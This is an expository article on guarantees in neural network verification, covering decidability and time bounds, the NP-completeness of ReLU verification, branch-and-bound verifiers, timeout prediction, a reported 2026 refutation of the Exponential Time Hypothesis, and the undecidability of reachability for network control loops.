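# Verification guarantees for neural networks with and without a known time bound

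## What a verification guarantee promises and how long it may take

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish whether a neural network meets a precise requirement on every input in a stated set. For an image classifier or a collision-avoidance system, that set usually contains infinitely many inputs, so testing can cover only some of them. Researchers have proved many theorems about when such proofs can be found, and these theorems differ in what they guarantee about time. Some guarantee that a program will eventually confirm a true property, but set no limit on how long it will take. Others give a running time that anyone can compute before the program starts. An engineer with a deployment date can plan around a known running time. If the only guarantee is eventual confirmation, it is much less clear what the engineer should do when the program has run for a week without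 a result.

### Networks, specifications and verifiers

For verification, a network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as pixel brightnesses, and returns another list, commonly one score per label. The label with the highest score is the network's answer. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases and applies a fixed nonlinear function to every entry of the result. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

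*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a specification as a condition on the input and a condition on the output. The output condition has the form f(N(x)) > 0, where N is the network and f turns its list of outputs into a single number. The verification problem is to determine whether the output condition holds for every x that meets the input condition. The standard example is local robustness. Its input condition allows every x whose entries each differ from those of a reference input x₀ by at most a small number ε. Its output condition requires the label of x₀ to keep the highest score.

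A network small enough to check by hand has one input x, two hidden neurons and two labels, A and B:

h₁ = ReLU(x + 1), h₂ = ReLU(x), score of A = h₁ + 0.5, score of B = h₂.

At x₀ = 0 the scores are 1.5 and 0, so the label is A. With ε = 1, local robustness requires the difference f(x) = h₁ − h₂ + 0.5 to stay above zero for every x from −1 to 1. The network meets this requirement because the difference rises from 0.5 at x = −1 to 1.5 at x = 0 and stays at 1.5 up to x = 1. The smallest difference, 0.5, is the margin, which measures how far the network is from violating its specification at its worst input.

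A verifier is a procedure that tries to prove or refute this kind of claim automatically. One simple method, interval arithmetic, carries a lower and an upper bound through the network layer by layer. Over the whole region, h₁ lies between 0 and 2 and h₂ between 0 and 1, so f lies between −0.5 and 2.5. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the property, because they include negative numbers. They are loose because the method does not account for h₁ and h₂ rising together. Splitting the region at x = 0 gives tighter bounds. On the left half, h₁ lies between 0 and 1 and h₂ equals 0, so f is at least 0.5. On the right half, h₁ is at least 1 and h₂ is at most 1, so f is again at least 0.5, which proves the property for the whole region. Branch and bound, the framework behind most leading verifiers, splits the problem like this whenever the bounds are inconclusive. The splits may divide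 the input region, or they may fix the sign of a neuron's input, as in the work of Ren and colleagues. In this small network, the split at x = 0 does both, because the input of h₂ is x.

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, give the usual definitions of soundness and completeness. A verification algorithm is sound if it produces only genuine counterexamples and valid proofs. It is complete if it produces one or the other for any network in a finite amount of time. Interval arithmetic without cutting is sound but incomplete, as the range from −0.5 to 2.5 showed. In practice, verifiers need a third outcome besides proof and counterexample. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) defines a verifier as a function that returns 1 for a proof of robustness, −1 for a counterexample and 0 for an inconclusive run.

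A guarantee that a verifier will finish in a finite amount of time sets no limit on how long it may take. In the two-neuron example, if we shrink the region to the numbers from 0 to 1 and change the constant so that f(x) = h₁ − h₂ − 1 + m, then f equals m everywhere in the region. On a piece of width w, interval arithmetic gives the bounds m − w and m + w, so a verifier that keeps halving the region must continue until the pieces are narrower than m. This takes 1,024 pieces if m is 0.001 and about a million if m is one millionth, so we can't predict the running time without knowing m. If m is exactly 0 and the specification requires only f ≥ 0, the property holds but the search never ends.

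Boetius and colleagues cite this combination of interval arithmetic and halving as a complete algorithm. It is complete only when the margin is not exactly zero, and they state a similar exclusion explicitly when they prove completeness for their own method. The search causes the problem here, not the network, because a verifier that tracked how h₁ and h₂ vary together would settle every one of these cases in a single step.

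### Grades of guarantee

The claim that a property "can be verified" may mean any of several things. From weakest to strongest:

1. The property is true. No input in the region violates it, whether or not anyone could ever show this.
2. A proof exists. Some finite argument, in a stated system of axioms and rules, establishes the property.
3. A search will find the proof eventually. Some program halts with a correct "yes" whenever the property holds, but may run forever when it fails. Questions with such a program are semi-decidable.
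4. A procedure always halts with the right yes or no, but nobody has a useful bound on when. Questions with such a procedure are decidable.
5. There is a known bound. Anyone can compute a limit on the running time from the network and the specification before the run starts.
6. A verdict arrives within a fixed budget, such as an hour on the machine at hand.

For any fixed, trustworthy proof system, some true statements about computer programs have no proof in that system. Alan Turing proved in 1937 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it eventually halts. If every true statement of the form "this program never halts" had a proof in the system, one could decide halting by running the program and searching for the proof in parallel until one of them finished. Since that is impossible, some programs run forever without any proof in the system that they do. This problem does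 not arise for a ReLU network with rational weights on a bounded region, because the network is linear on each of finitely many pieces and checking every piece gives a proof.

A machine can check whether a string of symbols is a valid proof, so if a proof exists, a program can in principle find it by trying all strings in order of length until one passes. This search may take very long. An alphabet of 100 symbols yields 100ⁿ strings of length n, and a theorem that a proof exists does not by itself limit the proof's length.

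Boetius and colleagues give an algorithm that always halts under stated conditions, but with no bound on how long it takes. It verifies claims about probabilities, for instance that a hiring network accepts disadvantaged applicants at no less than 80% of the rate for advantaged ones. The algorithm divides the input space into boxes and sorts them into those where the relevant condition certainly holds, those where it certainly fails, and those still undecided. The probabilities of the decided boxes give a lower and an upper bound on the probability in question. They prove that these bounds converge, assuming that the boundary between satisfaction and violation has probability zero. The algorithm therefore eventually reaches a verdict unless the quantity being checked is exactly at the threshold. The proof supposes that some positive share of the probability is never decided and derives a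 contradiction, which establishes that the bounds converge but not how fast.

In their experiments, the new algorithm solved four more instances than FairSquare, an earlier tool, on one benchmark with a 15-minute timeout. On a harder benchmark of their own, it solved seven of eight instances within an hour. These runs used the rule for choosing cuts that was fastest, although it does not meet the conditions of the completeness theorem. A modified rule that does meet them performed comparably, so the difference matters little in practice, but strictly speaking the theorem and the timings apply to different configurations. The method's bounds are valid at every moment, so a user who stops early still knows that the probability lies between two numbers.

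A known bound can also be too large to ensure a verdict in a practical amount of time. In a network with K ReLU neurons, a verifier that fixes the sign of one neuron's input at each split can make at most K splits along any branch, so it ends with at most 2ᴷ subproblems. The ACAS Xu networks, a much-studied collision-avoidance system for crewless aircraft, have 300 neurons each, which gives a bound of about 10⁹⁰ subproblems. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so a dramatically better worst case is unlikely. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) attributes complete verifiers' difficulty in scaling to their exponential running time, and *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes challenging properties as often infeasible to settle within reasonable compute budgets, despite considerable progress. Actual runs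 usually finish far below the bound, and better search can shorten them. Ren and colleagues cut average verification time by 17% to 30% on 500 image-classification problems, a gain that lets more instances finish within a given budget but doesn't lower the worst-case bound.

A time limit alone does not put a verifier in the top grade, because an operator can stop any program after an hour. The verifier must be guaranteed to reach a verdict within the limit. A single pass of interval arithmetic always finishes on time, but on the tiny network it finished without a verdict.

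### Two senses of "non-constructive"

People sometimes call a guarantee non-constructive when it comes without a usable procedure. They may mean either that an algorithm provably exists but nobody can say which one it is, or that the algorithm is fully specified but nobody can say how long it will take to run.

An algorithm can exist even if nobody can identify it. For one fixed network and one fixed specification, there are two candidate programs, one that prints "yes" and stops and one that prints "no" and stops. The network either meets the specification or does not, so one of these programs gives the right answer in constant time. The question "does this network meet this specification?" is therefore decidable, but this doesn't help with verification, because picking the right program is the original problem. This is why theorems about decidability always concern infinite families of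 questions, such as all ReLU networks with all robustness specifications, for which a single algorithm has to read each instance and answer accordingly.

Large families do not always remove the difficulty, though. In Sylver coinage, a game invented by John Conway, two players take turns naming positive integers. Nobody may name a sum of numbers already named, repetitions allowed, and whoever names 1 loses. R. L. Hutchings proved that every prime from 5 upwards is a winning opening. Opening with a larger multiple of such a prime p loses, because the opponent can reply with p, which makes the first number redundant and leaves the opponent in the same position as a player who opened with p. The only other openings are numbers of the form 2ᵃ·3ᵇ. By the same argument, no winning opening of this form can be a multiple of another. Any set of such numbers in which none divides another is finite,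 so only finitely many of them win.

There is an algorithm for opening moves that answers "win" if the number is a prime above 3 or appears in a certain finite table, and "lose" otherwise. It is fast and correct for infinitely many inputs, but no one has been able to write it down, because no one knows what is in the table, which may be empty. The first number in doubt is 16, and Conway, in *Five $1,000 Problems*, offered a prize to anyone who could establish who wins after that opening. Sicherman (2001), in *Guy's Twenty Questions in Sylver Coinage*, reports that 24 is not the right reply to 16, as had long been conjectured. UQ's *Sylver Coinage Game* (2014), an entry in a Stanford-hosted collection of open questions, lists the problem as unsolved. Even less was known in 2001 about positions in the middle of a game, where, according to Sicherman, the question might have been undecidable.

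Most verification theorems without time bounds are constructive in the ordinary mathematical sense, because they supply an explicit algorithm. One such algorithm tries every string as a proof, and another repeatedly halves the input region until the pieces are narrower than an unknown margin. Anyone can implement and run either one, but the theorems give no bound on how long it will take.

### Why an undecidable problem has no time bound

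Whether a forecast is possible turns out to depend on decidability, and the argument is short. Let P be a program that confirms the yes instances of some question: on an instance x, it halts if the answer is yes and runs forever if the answer is no. Suppose there is also a time bound for P. This is a computable function t, defined on every instance, such that P halts within t(x) steps whenever the answer for x is yes. Then the following procedure settles every instance:

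1. Compute t(x).
2. Run P on x for t(x) steps.
3. If P has halted, answer "yes". Otherwise answer "no".

The procedure is always correct, because P halts within t(x) steps if the true answer is yes and never halts if it is no. It also always finishes, because computing t(x) and running P for t(x) steps both take finite time. The question is therefore decidable. It follows that **if a question is undecidable, no program that confirms its yes instances, however well engineered, has a computable time bound.**

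The requirement that t be defined on every instance matters because, without it, we could get a "bound" by running P and reporting the number of steps it took. This works on yes instances, but on no instances P runs forever, and a user waiting for the forecast cannot tell which kind of instance they have.

The halting problem illustrates the lemma. Running a program can confirm that it halts, but because halting is undecidable, there is no computable limit on how long this might take. Every program that halts does so after a definite number of steps, and only finitely many programs have a given length n, so some number B(n) exceeds the running times of all those that halt. However, no general method can compute B(n), or any upper bound on it, from n. Every computable function falls below B at infinitely many lengths, since if it did so at only finitely many, a table could correct the exceptions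 and give a computable upper bound. Rice's theorem extends undecidability to nearly every question about the behaviour of arbitrary programs, so a time-bounded guarantee at that level of generality requires narrowing the class of systems, weakening the specification or accepting runs that end without a verdict.

The lemma also shows what we can conclude from a timeout. Under an unbounded guarantee, if a verifier runs for a week without confirming a property, the property may be false, or it may be true and take eight days to confirm. If a bound t(x) is known and the run passes it without a confirmation, the property must be false.

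Conversely, if a procedure halts on every instance, its running time is computable, because we can run the procedure and count the steps. Every decidable question therefore has a time bound in the sense of the lemma, but this bound doesn't help with planning, because computing it this way takes as long as answering the question. The halving search has a milder version of the same problem. The margin m determines how many pieces the search needs, but anyone who has computed m already knows whether the network meets its specification. A useful bound must take much less time to compute than the run itself, and it must be small enough to fit the time available. The bound of 2ᴷ pieces for ReLU networks is easy to compute, since it requires only a count of the neurons, but at 300 neurons it is too large by some eighty orders of magnitude.

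## Exact verification of ReLU networks: a known worst case and a practical time limit

### From neurons to linear programs

The 2ᵏ bound follows from the two straight pieces of the ReLU function. A neuron is active when it passes its input on unchanged and inactive when it outputs 0. An activation pattern assigns one of these two states to every neuron, so k neurons have 2ᵏ patterns. Once we fix a pattern, every score is a linear function of the network's inputs plus a constant. The inputs that produce the pattern are those that satisfy one linear inequality per neuron.

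A linear program is the problem of minimising a linear function subject to linear inequalities, and it can be solved in polynomial time. If the specification also consists of linear inequalities, a verifier can take the patterns one by one and solve a linear program to find the worst input in each. It either finds a violation or, after at most 2ᵏ programs, proves that the network meets the specification. If each program takes at most p(L) steps on a network and specification of total length L, verification takes at most about 2ᵏ · p(L) steps. This bound doesn't depend on the margin, unlike the running time of the halving search.

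The bound is pessimistic because most patterns are usually impossible. In the two-neuron network from the previous section, h₁ is active from x = −1 upwards and h₂ from x = 0 upwards, so no input makes h₂ active and h₁ inactive. When a network has few inputs, geometry gives a tighter bound. In a space of n dimensions, m flat cuts produce at most C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,n) pieces, where C(m,i) is the number of ways to choose i things from m. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons. On any piece where the earlier layers are linear, the next layer makes 50 flat cuts and so divides the piece into at most 2,369,936 smaller ones. Six layers therefore give at most 1.8 × 10³⁸ possible patterns. This is far fewer than 10⁹⁰, but checking them all at a billion linear programs per second would still take more than 10²¹ years.

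The specification can also reduce the number of cases to check. Over a small input region, many neurons never change state, and interval arithmetic can often show this quickly. Only the remaining neurons, called unstable, need a case split. With u unstable neurons, the bound falls to 2ᵘ cases, so the same network may be easy to verify around one image and impractical to verify around another.

### Why the worst case is probably bad for every method

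In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published a proof that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found flaws in both halves of the proof and repaired them. The verification problem is to decide whether some input satisfying one set of linear inequalities produces an output satisfying another. A verifier uses the output inequalities to describe a violation, so a "yes" answer means that a counterexample exists.

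Membership in NP requires every "yes" answer to have a short proof. Katz and colleagues proposed the violating input as the proof, since a checker can run it through the network. But that input is a list of real numbers, and they did not show that some violating input can be written down briefly. Sälzer and Lange instead use the activation pattern, which takes k bits, and one linear program then checks whether the pattern contains a violation. A standard theorem guarantees that if this linear program has a solution, it has one of polynomial length, which also supplies the missing bound on the input. Their argument also shows that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons is limited to a constant, however many inputs and weights there are, because all of the exponential difficulty comes from the neurons' on-off choices.

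The other half of the proof shows that a fast verifier would also solve 3-SAT quickly. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "X or not Y or Z", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all of them. The translation gives each variable one network input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and builds the formula from small pieces of network:

- "not x" becomes 1 − x.
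- "a or b or c" becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c), which equals 0 if all three are 0 and equals 1 if at least one of them is 1.
- The output adds up the clauses. With m clauses, it equals m exactly when every clause holds.

Network inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, which can make an unsatisfiable formula appear satisfied. For example, no assignment satisfies "(X or X or X) and (not X or not X or not X)", but the input x = ½ sends 1.5 into each clause, so both clauses output 1 and the sum is 2, as if the formula were satisfied. The translation therefore has to force each input to be exactly 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues tried to do this with a device that detects values within a small ε of 0 or 1, but Sälzer and Lange found that it had similar problems. An exact alternative is ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x), the distance from x to ½. If the specification requires this distance to be ½ for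 every variable, each input must be 0 or 1, and the network has a suitable input exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment. For n variables and m clauses, the construction uses 2n + m ReLU neurons.

Sälzer and Lange show that the verification problem stays NP-hard under obvious restrictions, such as allowing only a single hidden layer and a single output, or limiting weights and biases to one negative value, zero and one positive value. But NP-hardness concerns the hardest instances in a family, so we can't infer from it how long a particular network will take to verify.

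### Branch and bound on two neurons

Branch and bound avoids most of the 2ᵘ cases, because it abandons a branch as soon as a rough bound settles it. The following network has two inputs, x and y, each between −1 and 1:

a = ReLU(x + y), b = ReLU(x − y), f = 2.5 − a − b.

The specification requires f > 0 everywhere. The smallest value of f is in fact 0.5, but the verifier has to find this out.

1. **Attack.** The verifier first looks for a violation by evaluating f at promising inputs. At x = y = 1 it gets a = 2, b = 0 and f = 0.5. This is no violation, but it shows that the minimum is at most 0.5.
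2. **Bound.** Both x + y and x − y range from −2 to 2, so a and b lie between 0 and 2, and interval arithmetic gives f ≥ −1.5. A linear relaxation, which replaces each ReLU by straight lines above and below it, does better. Between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) never exceeds z/2 + 1. Adding this bound for a and b gives a + b ≤ x + 2, so f ≥ 0.5 − x, which is at least −0.5. The minimum therefore lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and the verifier has to split.
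3. **Split on a.** If a is inactive, f = 2.5 − b. Since b is at most 2, f is at least 0.5, and this branch is finished without a split on b.
4. **Bound the other branch.** If a is active, it equals x + y exactly. The relaxation of b then gives f ≥ 1.5 − 1.5x − 0.5y, which still falls to −0.5 at x = y = 1.
5. **Split on b.** If b is active as well, f = 2.5 − 2x, which is at least 0.5. If b is inactive, f = 2.5 − x − y, which is also at least 0.5. No branch remains open, so the property holds.

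This took bounds on five problems: the original, the two halves, and the two parts of one half. If we replace 2.5 by a constant c, the true minimum becomes c − 2 and the bound in step 2 becomes c − 3. If c is above 3, the verifier finishes at step 2. If c is 2 or less, the attack in step 1 finds a violation. Any other value of c takes the same five bounds, even if c is 2.000001 and the margin is one millionth. In the previous section, interval arithmetic with halving of the input region needed a million pieces for a margin that small. Splitting on neurons can be slow, but it always ends because there are finitely many neurons to split.

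The example leaves out two choices that matter a great deal on a real network, namely which neuron to split next and how much computation to spend on each bound. αβ-CROWN, one of the leading verifiers, tightens its bounds by tuning the slopes of the lines in its relaxation and by using the splits made so far. It runs many branches in parallel on a graphics processor. VeriNet, another branch-and-bound verifier, passes its bounds to a linear-programming solver. Because the relaxed problem can have solutions that the real network does not, VeriNet follows each candidate counterexample with a local search for a real one, and splits if it finds none.

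### What verifiers settle before the time runs out

In *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025) ran three branch-and-bound verifiers, αβ-CROWN, VeriNet and Oval, on a range of benchmarks with a fixed time limit per instance. They counted an instance as solved if the verifier found a proof or a counterexample.

| Benchmark | Instances | αβ-CROWN | VeriNet | Oval |
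|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×100 | 960 | 868 (90%) | 580 (60%) | 430 (45%) |
| 8×100 | 947 | 767 (81%) | 501 (53%) | 387 (41%) |
| Conv Small | 980 | 979 (99.9%) | 931 (95%) | 958 (98%) |
| Conv Big | 929 | 918 (99%) | 868 (93%) | 842 (91%) |
| ResNet 2B | 703 | 619 (88%) | 576 (82%) | – |
| Marabou | 500 | 193 (39%) | 176 (35%) | 187 (37%) |

The names 5×100 and 8×100 give the number of layers and the number of neurons in each, so the crude bounds for these networks are around 2⁵⁰⁰ and 2⁸⁰⁰ cases. αβ-CROWN still settled most of the instances. The convolutional networks (Conv Small and Conv Big) have many more neurons but were easier. The number of neurons is therefore a poor guide to running time, and Kaulen and colleagues note that researchers do not know what makes some instances harder than others.

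On the Marabou benchmark, αβ-CROWN used 51.7 hours of GPU time and left 307 instances unsolved, so the unsolved instances took at most about ten minutes each on average. The other two verifiers' totals on this benchmark also fit a limit of ten minutes per instance. If that was the limit, αβ-CROWN spent about 99% of its time there on runs that ended without a verdict.

We cannot conclude whether the property holds for any of those 307 instances. When the time runs out, the verifier has a lower bound on the minimum of f that is not yet positive and an upper bound that is still positive. In the small example, a verifier that stopped after step 2 would have shown only that the minimum lay between −0.5 and 0.5. That range is worth reporting, but the property could still hold or fail. We also cannot treat the share of finished branches as the probability that the property holds, because a verifier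 may have closed 99% of its branches and the only violation may be in the remaining 1%.

The table also shows how much a timeout depends on the program. On the 5×100 benchmark, αβ-CROWN solved 438 more instances than Oval. So at least 438 of the instances Oval left unsolved could be solved within the same time limit, but a user of Oval could not have known this.

Anyone who uses verification to estimate how robust a network is across many inputs would be mistaken to drop the unsolved instances and report the share of the rest that passed, because the hard instances may well differ from the easy ones. It is safer to report a range, counting the unsolved instances first as failures and then as passes. For αβ-CROWN on the Marabou benchmark, that range is 61 percentage points wide.

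### Predicting a timeout

Runs that end without a verdict can use most of the computing time, so Kaulen and colleagues built a system to recognise them early. They first ran each verifier on a set of training instances up to the time limit, recording the search's progress at regular checkpoints and, at the end, whether it had succeeded. For each checkpoint, they then trained a classifier to predict whether an instance would still be unsolved at the limit.

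The classifier uses some measurements that are available near the start, such as the gap between the two highest scores on the original input, the bounds from the verifier's first rough attempt, how close an attack came to a violation and the number of unstable neurons. Others change as the search proceeds, such as the number of branches, the fraction already verified and the current bounds on the minimum. On a new instance, the verifier pauses at each checkpoint and the classifier estimates how likely a timeout is. If the estimate exceeds a threshold θ, the verifier stops and returns "unknown". A user can set θ to 0.5 to prioritize saving time or to 0.99 to prioritize getting verdicts.

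The method reduced total running time by 64% on average while solving a comparable number of instances. A wrong prediction can turn a possible verdict into "unknown" but cannot produce a false proof, so the method does not reduce soundness.

Such a prediction is not a time bound, because the classifier learns from past runs of one verifier under one time limit and can be wrong, even at high confidence, on an instance unlike those in its training set. The number of unstable neurons can be used for both a bound and a prediction. For any network with 20 unstable neurons on the input region, the search needs at most about a million branches. When the classifier uses the same number to predict that a run will fail, it relies on the outcomes of similar past instances.

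### Does a termination proof give a step count?

Some verifiers split the input region rather than the neurons, so they again risk halving regions forever. VeRAPAk, one such framework, passes each region to an external verifier and, if that verifier returns "unknown", splits the region and tries again. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) proves that this loop must stop. The proof was checked with Dafny, a programming language whose tools verify mathematical claims about code.

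The argument relies on the finite precision of computer arithmetic. The smallest gap between two single-precision numbers is 2⁻¹⁴⁹. If a side of the region has width W₀ and each cut divides it into d parts, then after K = ⌈log_d(W₀/2⁻¹⁴⁹)⌉ cuts the side is too narrow to divide again. With N inputs, a chain of ever smaller regions has at most N × K steps. For five inputs of width 1 and cuts that halve a side, K is 149 and the chain has at most 745 steps.

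The explicit number in the theorem is the depth of the search. Each cut produces several regions, and all of them may need work. If the engine divides M inputs into d parts each at once, every region has dᴹ children, and the total can reach 1 + dᴹ + d²ᴹ and so on up to the full depth. When the engine halves one input at a time in the five-input example, the last level alone may hold 2⁷⁴⁵ regions, or about 10²²⁴. We can compute this step count in advance, but it is far larger than the 10⁹⁰ patterns of an ACAS Xu network. To turn it into a running time, we would also need a bound on the time each call to the external verifier takes.

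The theorem also doesn't guarantee a verdict, only that the loop eventually stops. Davis and colleagues deliberately cover the worst case, in which the external tools return "unknown" for every region. VeRAPAk still halts in that case, but without having proved or refuted anything. The proof also assumes that the external tools are sound. A separate theorem establishes that the cuts never lose a part of the region.

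### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-completeness suggests that exact verification has no polynomial-time algorithm, but it leaves open how much time the best algorithm needs, anywhere between a polynomial and 2ᵏ. Theorists have long narrowed this range by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. The ETH states that 3-SAT on n variables requires at least 2^(δn) steps for some fixed δ > 0. If the ETH is true, the translation of 3-SAT into networks rules out any verifier whose exponent grows more slowly than the number of ReLU neurons.

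The ETH is false, as two AI systems showed independently in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm that an internal Claude research model found on October 16 without human input, and the proof has been formalized in the proof checker Lean. OpenAI's preprint is dated the following day. Both algorithms count the satisfying assignments of a formula with n variables in time 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)), where the O hides a constant factor. According to *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026), OpenAI's bound improves to 2^(O(n/√log n)) when the number of clauses is at most a fixed multiple of the number of variables. Under either bound, the exponent shrinks as a fraction of n, but extremely slowly.

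Every lower bound that assumes the ETH has now lost its basis. Verification is still NP-complete, since that result never depended on the ETH. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) argues that most of the lost lower bounds can be rebuilt with little loss. It uses the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990, and proves it equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε > 0. The new algorithms are consistent with this claim because n/√log n eventually exceeds n^(1−ε) for every fixed ε > 0.

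Brunner and colleagues also prove a general rule for transferring the Satisfiability Hypothesis to other problems. Network verification is not among their examples, but the rule applies to the construction above because its 2n + m neurons grow in proportion to the size of the formula. If the hypothesis is true, no exact verifier can verify networks with k ReLU neurons in time 2^(k^0.99) times a polynomial in the size of the network. The ETH would rule out slightly more, but the difference has no practical importance.

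The new algorithms could make verifiers faster only if we can translate network verification into 3-SAT without adding too many variables. A translation from 3-SAT to networks does not help. Strassle and Subercaseaux (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, show how a translation can erase the gain. The best standard translation turns a computation that guesses some bits and checks them, in t steps altogether, into a 3-SAT formula with about t log t variables. The new algorithm then takes 2^(O(t√log t)) steps, which is worse than trying every guess. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) reports the same obstacle for several graph problems whose solutions must be connected, since a natural encoding of connectedness also adds a logarithmic factor.

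Strassle and Subercaseaux avoid this obstacle by cutting the computation into short blocks, and prove that 2^(O(t/√log t)) steps are enough for any such computation. This doesn't help with verification either. The t in their theorem counts every step, including the work of checking the guess, whereas the running time of case splitting is exponential only in k, the number of guessed bits. An ACAS Xu network has 13,000 weights, so t is at least 13,000 just to read it. With the hidden constant set to one, the general method would need about 2³⁵⁰⁰ steps, compared with 2³⁰⁰ cases for enumerating the patterns. A faster verifier would need a new algorithm that exploits the structure of networks directly, and the refutation of the ETH only removes one reason to think no such algorithm exists.

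Even for 3-SAT itself, the gain lies far out of reach. Before October, the fastest algorithm for general 3-SAT took about 1.307ⁿ steps, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in an online list of open problems. It sets the variables in random order, flipping a coin whenever the formula doesn't force a value. As an illustration, suppose that the new method took exactly exp(n/√ln n) steps, with a hidden constant of one. It would win once

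n/√ln n < n · ln 1.307, which means √ln n > 1/0.2677 ≈ 3.735, or n > e^13.95 ≈ 1.1 million.

At that size, both methods take about 10^133,000 steps. The illustration is also very sensitive to the constant. Writing the bound with base 2, as both papers do, multiplies the exponent by 0.69 and lowers the crossover to about 800 variables, where each method still takes more than 10^94 steps.

The real constants are much larger than one. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimates that Anthropic's algorithm overtakes the best earlier ones at about 2^(2.2 × 10¹²) variables, and improves it to lower this to about 2^(8.6 × 10⁹), a number with more than two billion digits. For OpenAI's algorithm, Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the version in the main text tries every assignment on any formula with fewer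 than 2^(10¹⁰) variables. Better engineering will not bring the crossover down to practical sizes, at least for the known type of construction. Majdoddin shows that no algorithm in a class that includes Anthropic's can gain on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, and a formula that long would not fit in the observable universe.

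## Networks that act in a loop: when only violations can be confirmed

The bounds for ReLU networks apply only to a single run. A collision-avoidance system runs every second, and its advice changes the network's next input. To show that such a system is safe, we have to rule out a bad state after any number of runs. Without a limit on that number, the computable time bound no longer holds.

### The control loop and its reachability question

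In *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, Schilling and Zimmermann describe such a loop with two functions. The controller N is a ReLU network that reads the current state x and returns a control input u = N(x). The plant P (the system being controlled) takes x and u and returns the next state P(x, u). In cruise control, the state could be the gap to the car in front and the closing speed, the control input could be an acceleration, and the plant could describe how both cars move over the next tenth of a second.

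The reachability question is whether some allowed starting state leads to a bad state after some number of steps k. Linear inequalities define both the set of allowed starting states and the set of bad states. If the answer is yes, a violation exists; if it is no, the system is safe for all time.

For a single run of a ReLU network, the corresponding question is NP-complete. When k can be any number, Schilling and Zimmermann prove that the question is undecidable, even for the trivial plant P(x, u) = u, which returns the network's output as its next input. A network that takes its own output as input is a recurrent network, and Siegelmann and Sontag proved a similar result for recurrent networks in 1991, with a slightly different activation function.

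### A network that runs a program

The proof builds a network that carries out one step of a two-counter machine each time it runs. A two-counter machine is a program with numbered lines and two counters, c₀ and c₁, that hold whole numbers of 0 or more. INC(i) adds 1 to counter i. DEC(i) subtracts 1, unless the counter is already 0. JZ(i, m) jumps to line m if counter i is 0 and otherwise continues with the next line. The last line is STOP. No algorithm can decide, for every two-counter machine, whether it reaches STOP.

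Three numbers describe everything about the machine at a given moment: the current line p and the two counters. The network takes these three numbers as input and returns their values after the next instruction. It contains one small gadget per instruction, and all gadgets run at once, so each needs a signal a that equals 1 if its own line is the current one and 0 otherwise. For line n, two formulas produce the signal:

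h = ReLU(p − n + 1), a = ReLU(h − 2·ReLU(h − 1)).

If p = n, then h = 1 and a = 1. If p is smaller, h is 0, and if p is larger, the expression inside the outer ReLU is 0 or negative, so a = 0 in both cases. We can then write the gadgets for counter 0 as follows:

- INC(0) returns c₀ + a as the new counter and p + a as the new line.
- DEC(0) returns ReLU(c₀ − a) and p + a.
- JZ(0, m) leaves the counter alone and computes z = ReLU(a − c₀), which is 1 only if the line is current and the counter is 0. The new line is p + a + (m − n − 1)·z.

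A gadget with a = 0 returns its input unchanged. A program with k lines has k − 1 gadgets, since STOP needs none, and on every run before the program reaches STOP, all but one of them return the input unchanged. The output layer adds up the results and subtracts the input k − 2 times, which leaves the result of the active gadget.

Take this program:

0: INC(0)
1: JZ(0, 0)
2: STOP

It has two gadgets, so the output layer subtracts one copy of the input. Written as (p, c₀, c₁), the first three runs are:

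| Run | Input | Gadget for line 0 | Gadget for line 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 0) |
| 3 | (2, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 0) |

If we declare every state with p = 2 bad, the loop reaches a bad state after two runs and stays there. If we change line 1 to JZ(1, 0), it tests the other counter, which is always 0, so the program jumps back every time. The states are then (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 2, 0), (0, 2, 0) and so on. The loop never reaches a bad state, but c₀ keeps growing, so no state repeats and we can't prove safety by waiting for a repetition.

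An algorithm that answered the reachability question for all such loops would also decide which two-counter machines stop, and no algorithm can do that. The proof uses an ordinary network with whole-number weights, three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers, in a loop with a single starting state. Schilling and Zimmermann also show that one hidden layer is enough. They place the original layers side by side and let each run of the loop compute one layer, which requires more inputs and outputs. The problem therefore remains undecidable even if the network is shallow or the plant is simple.

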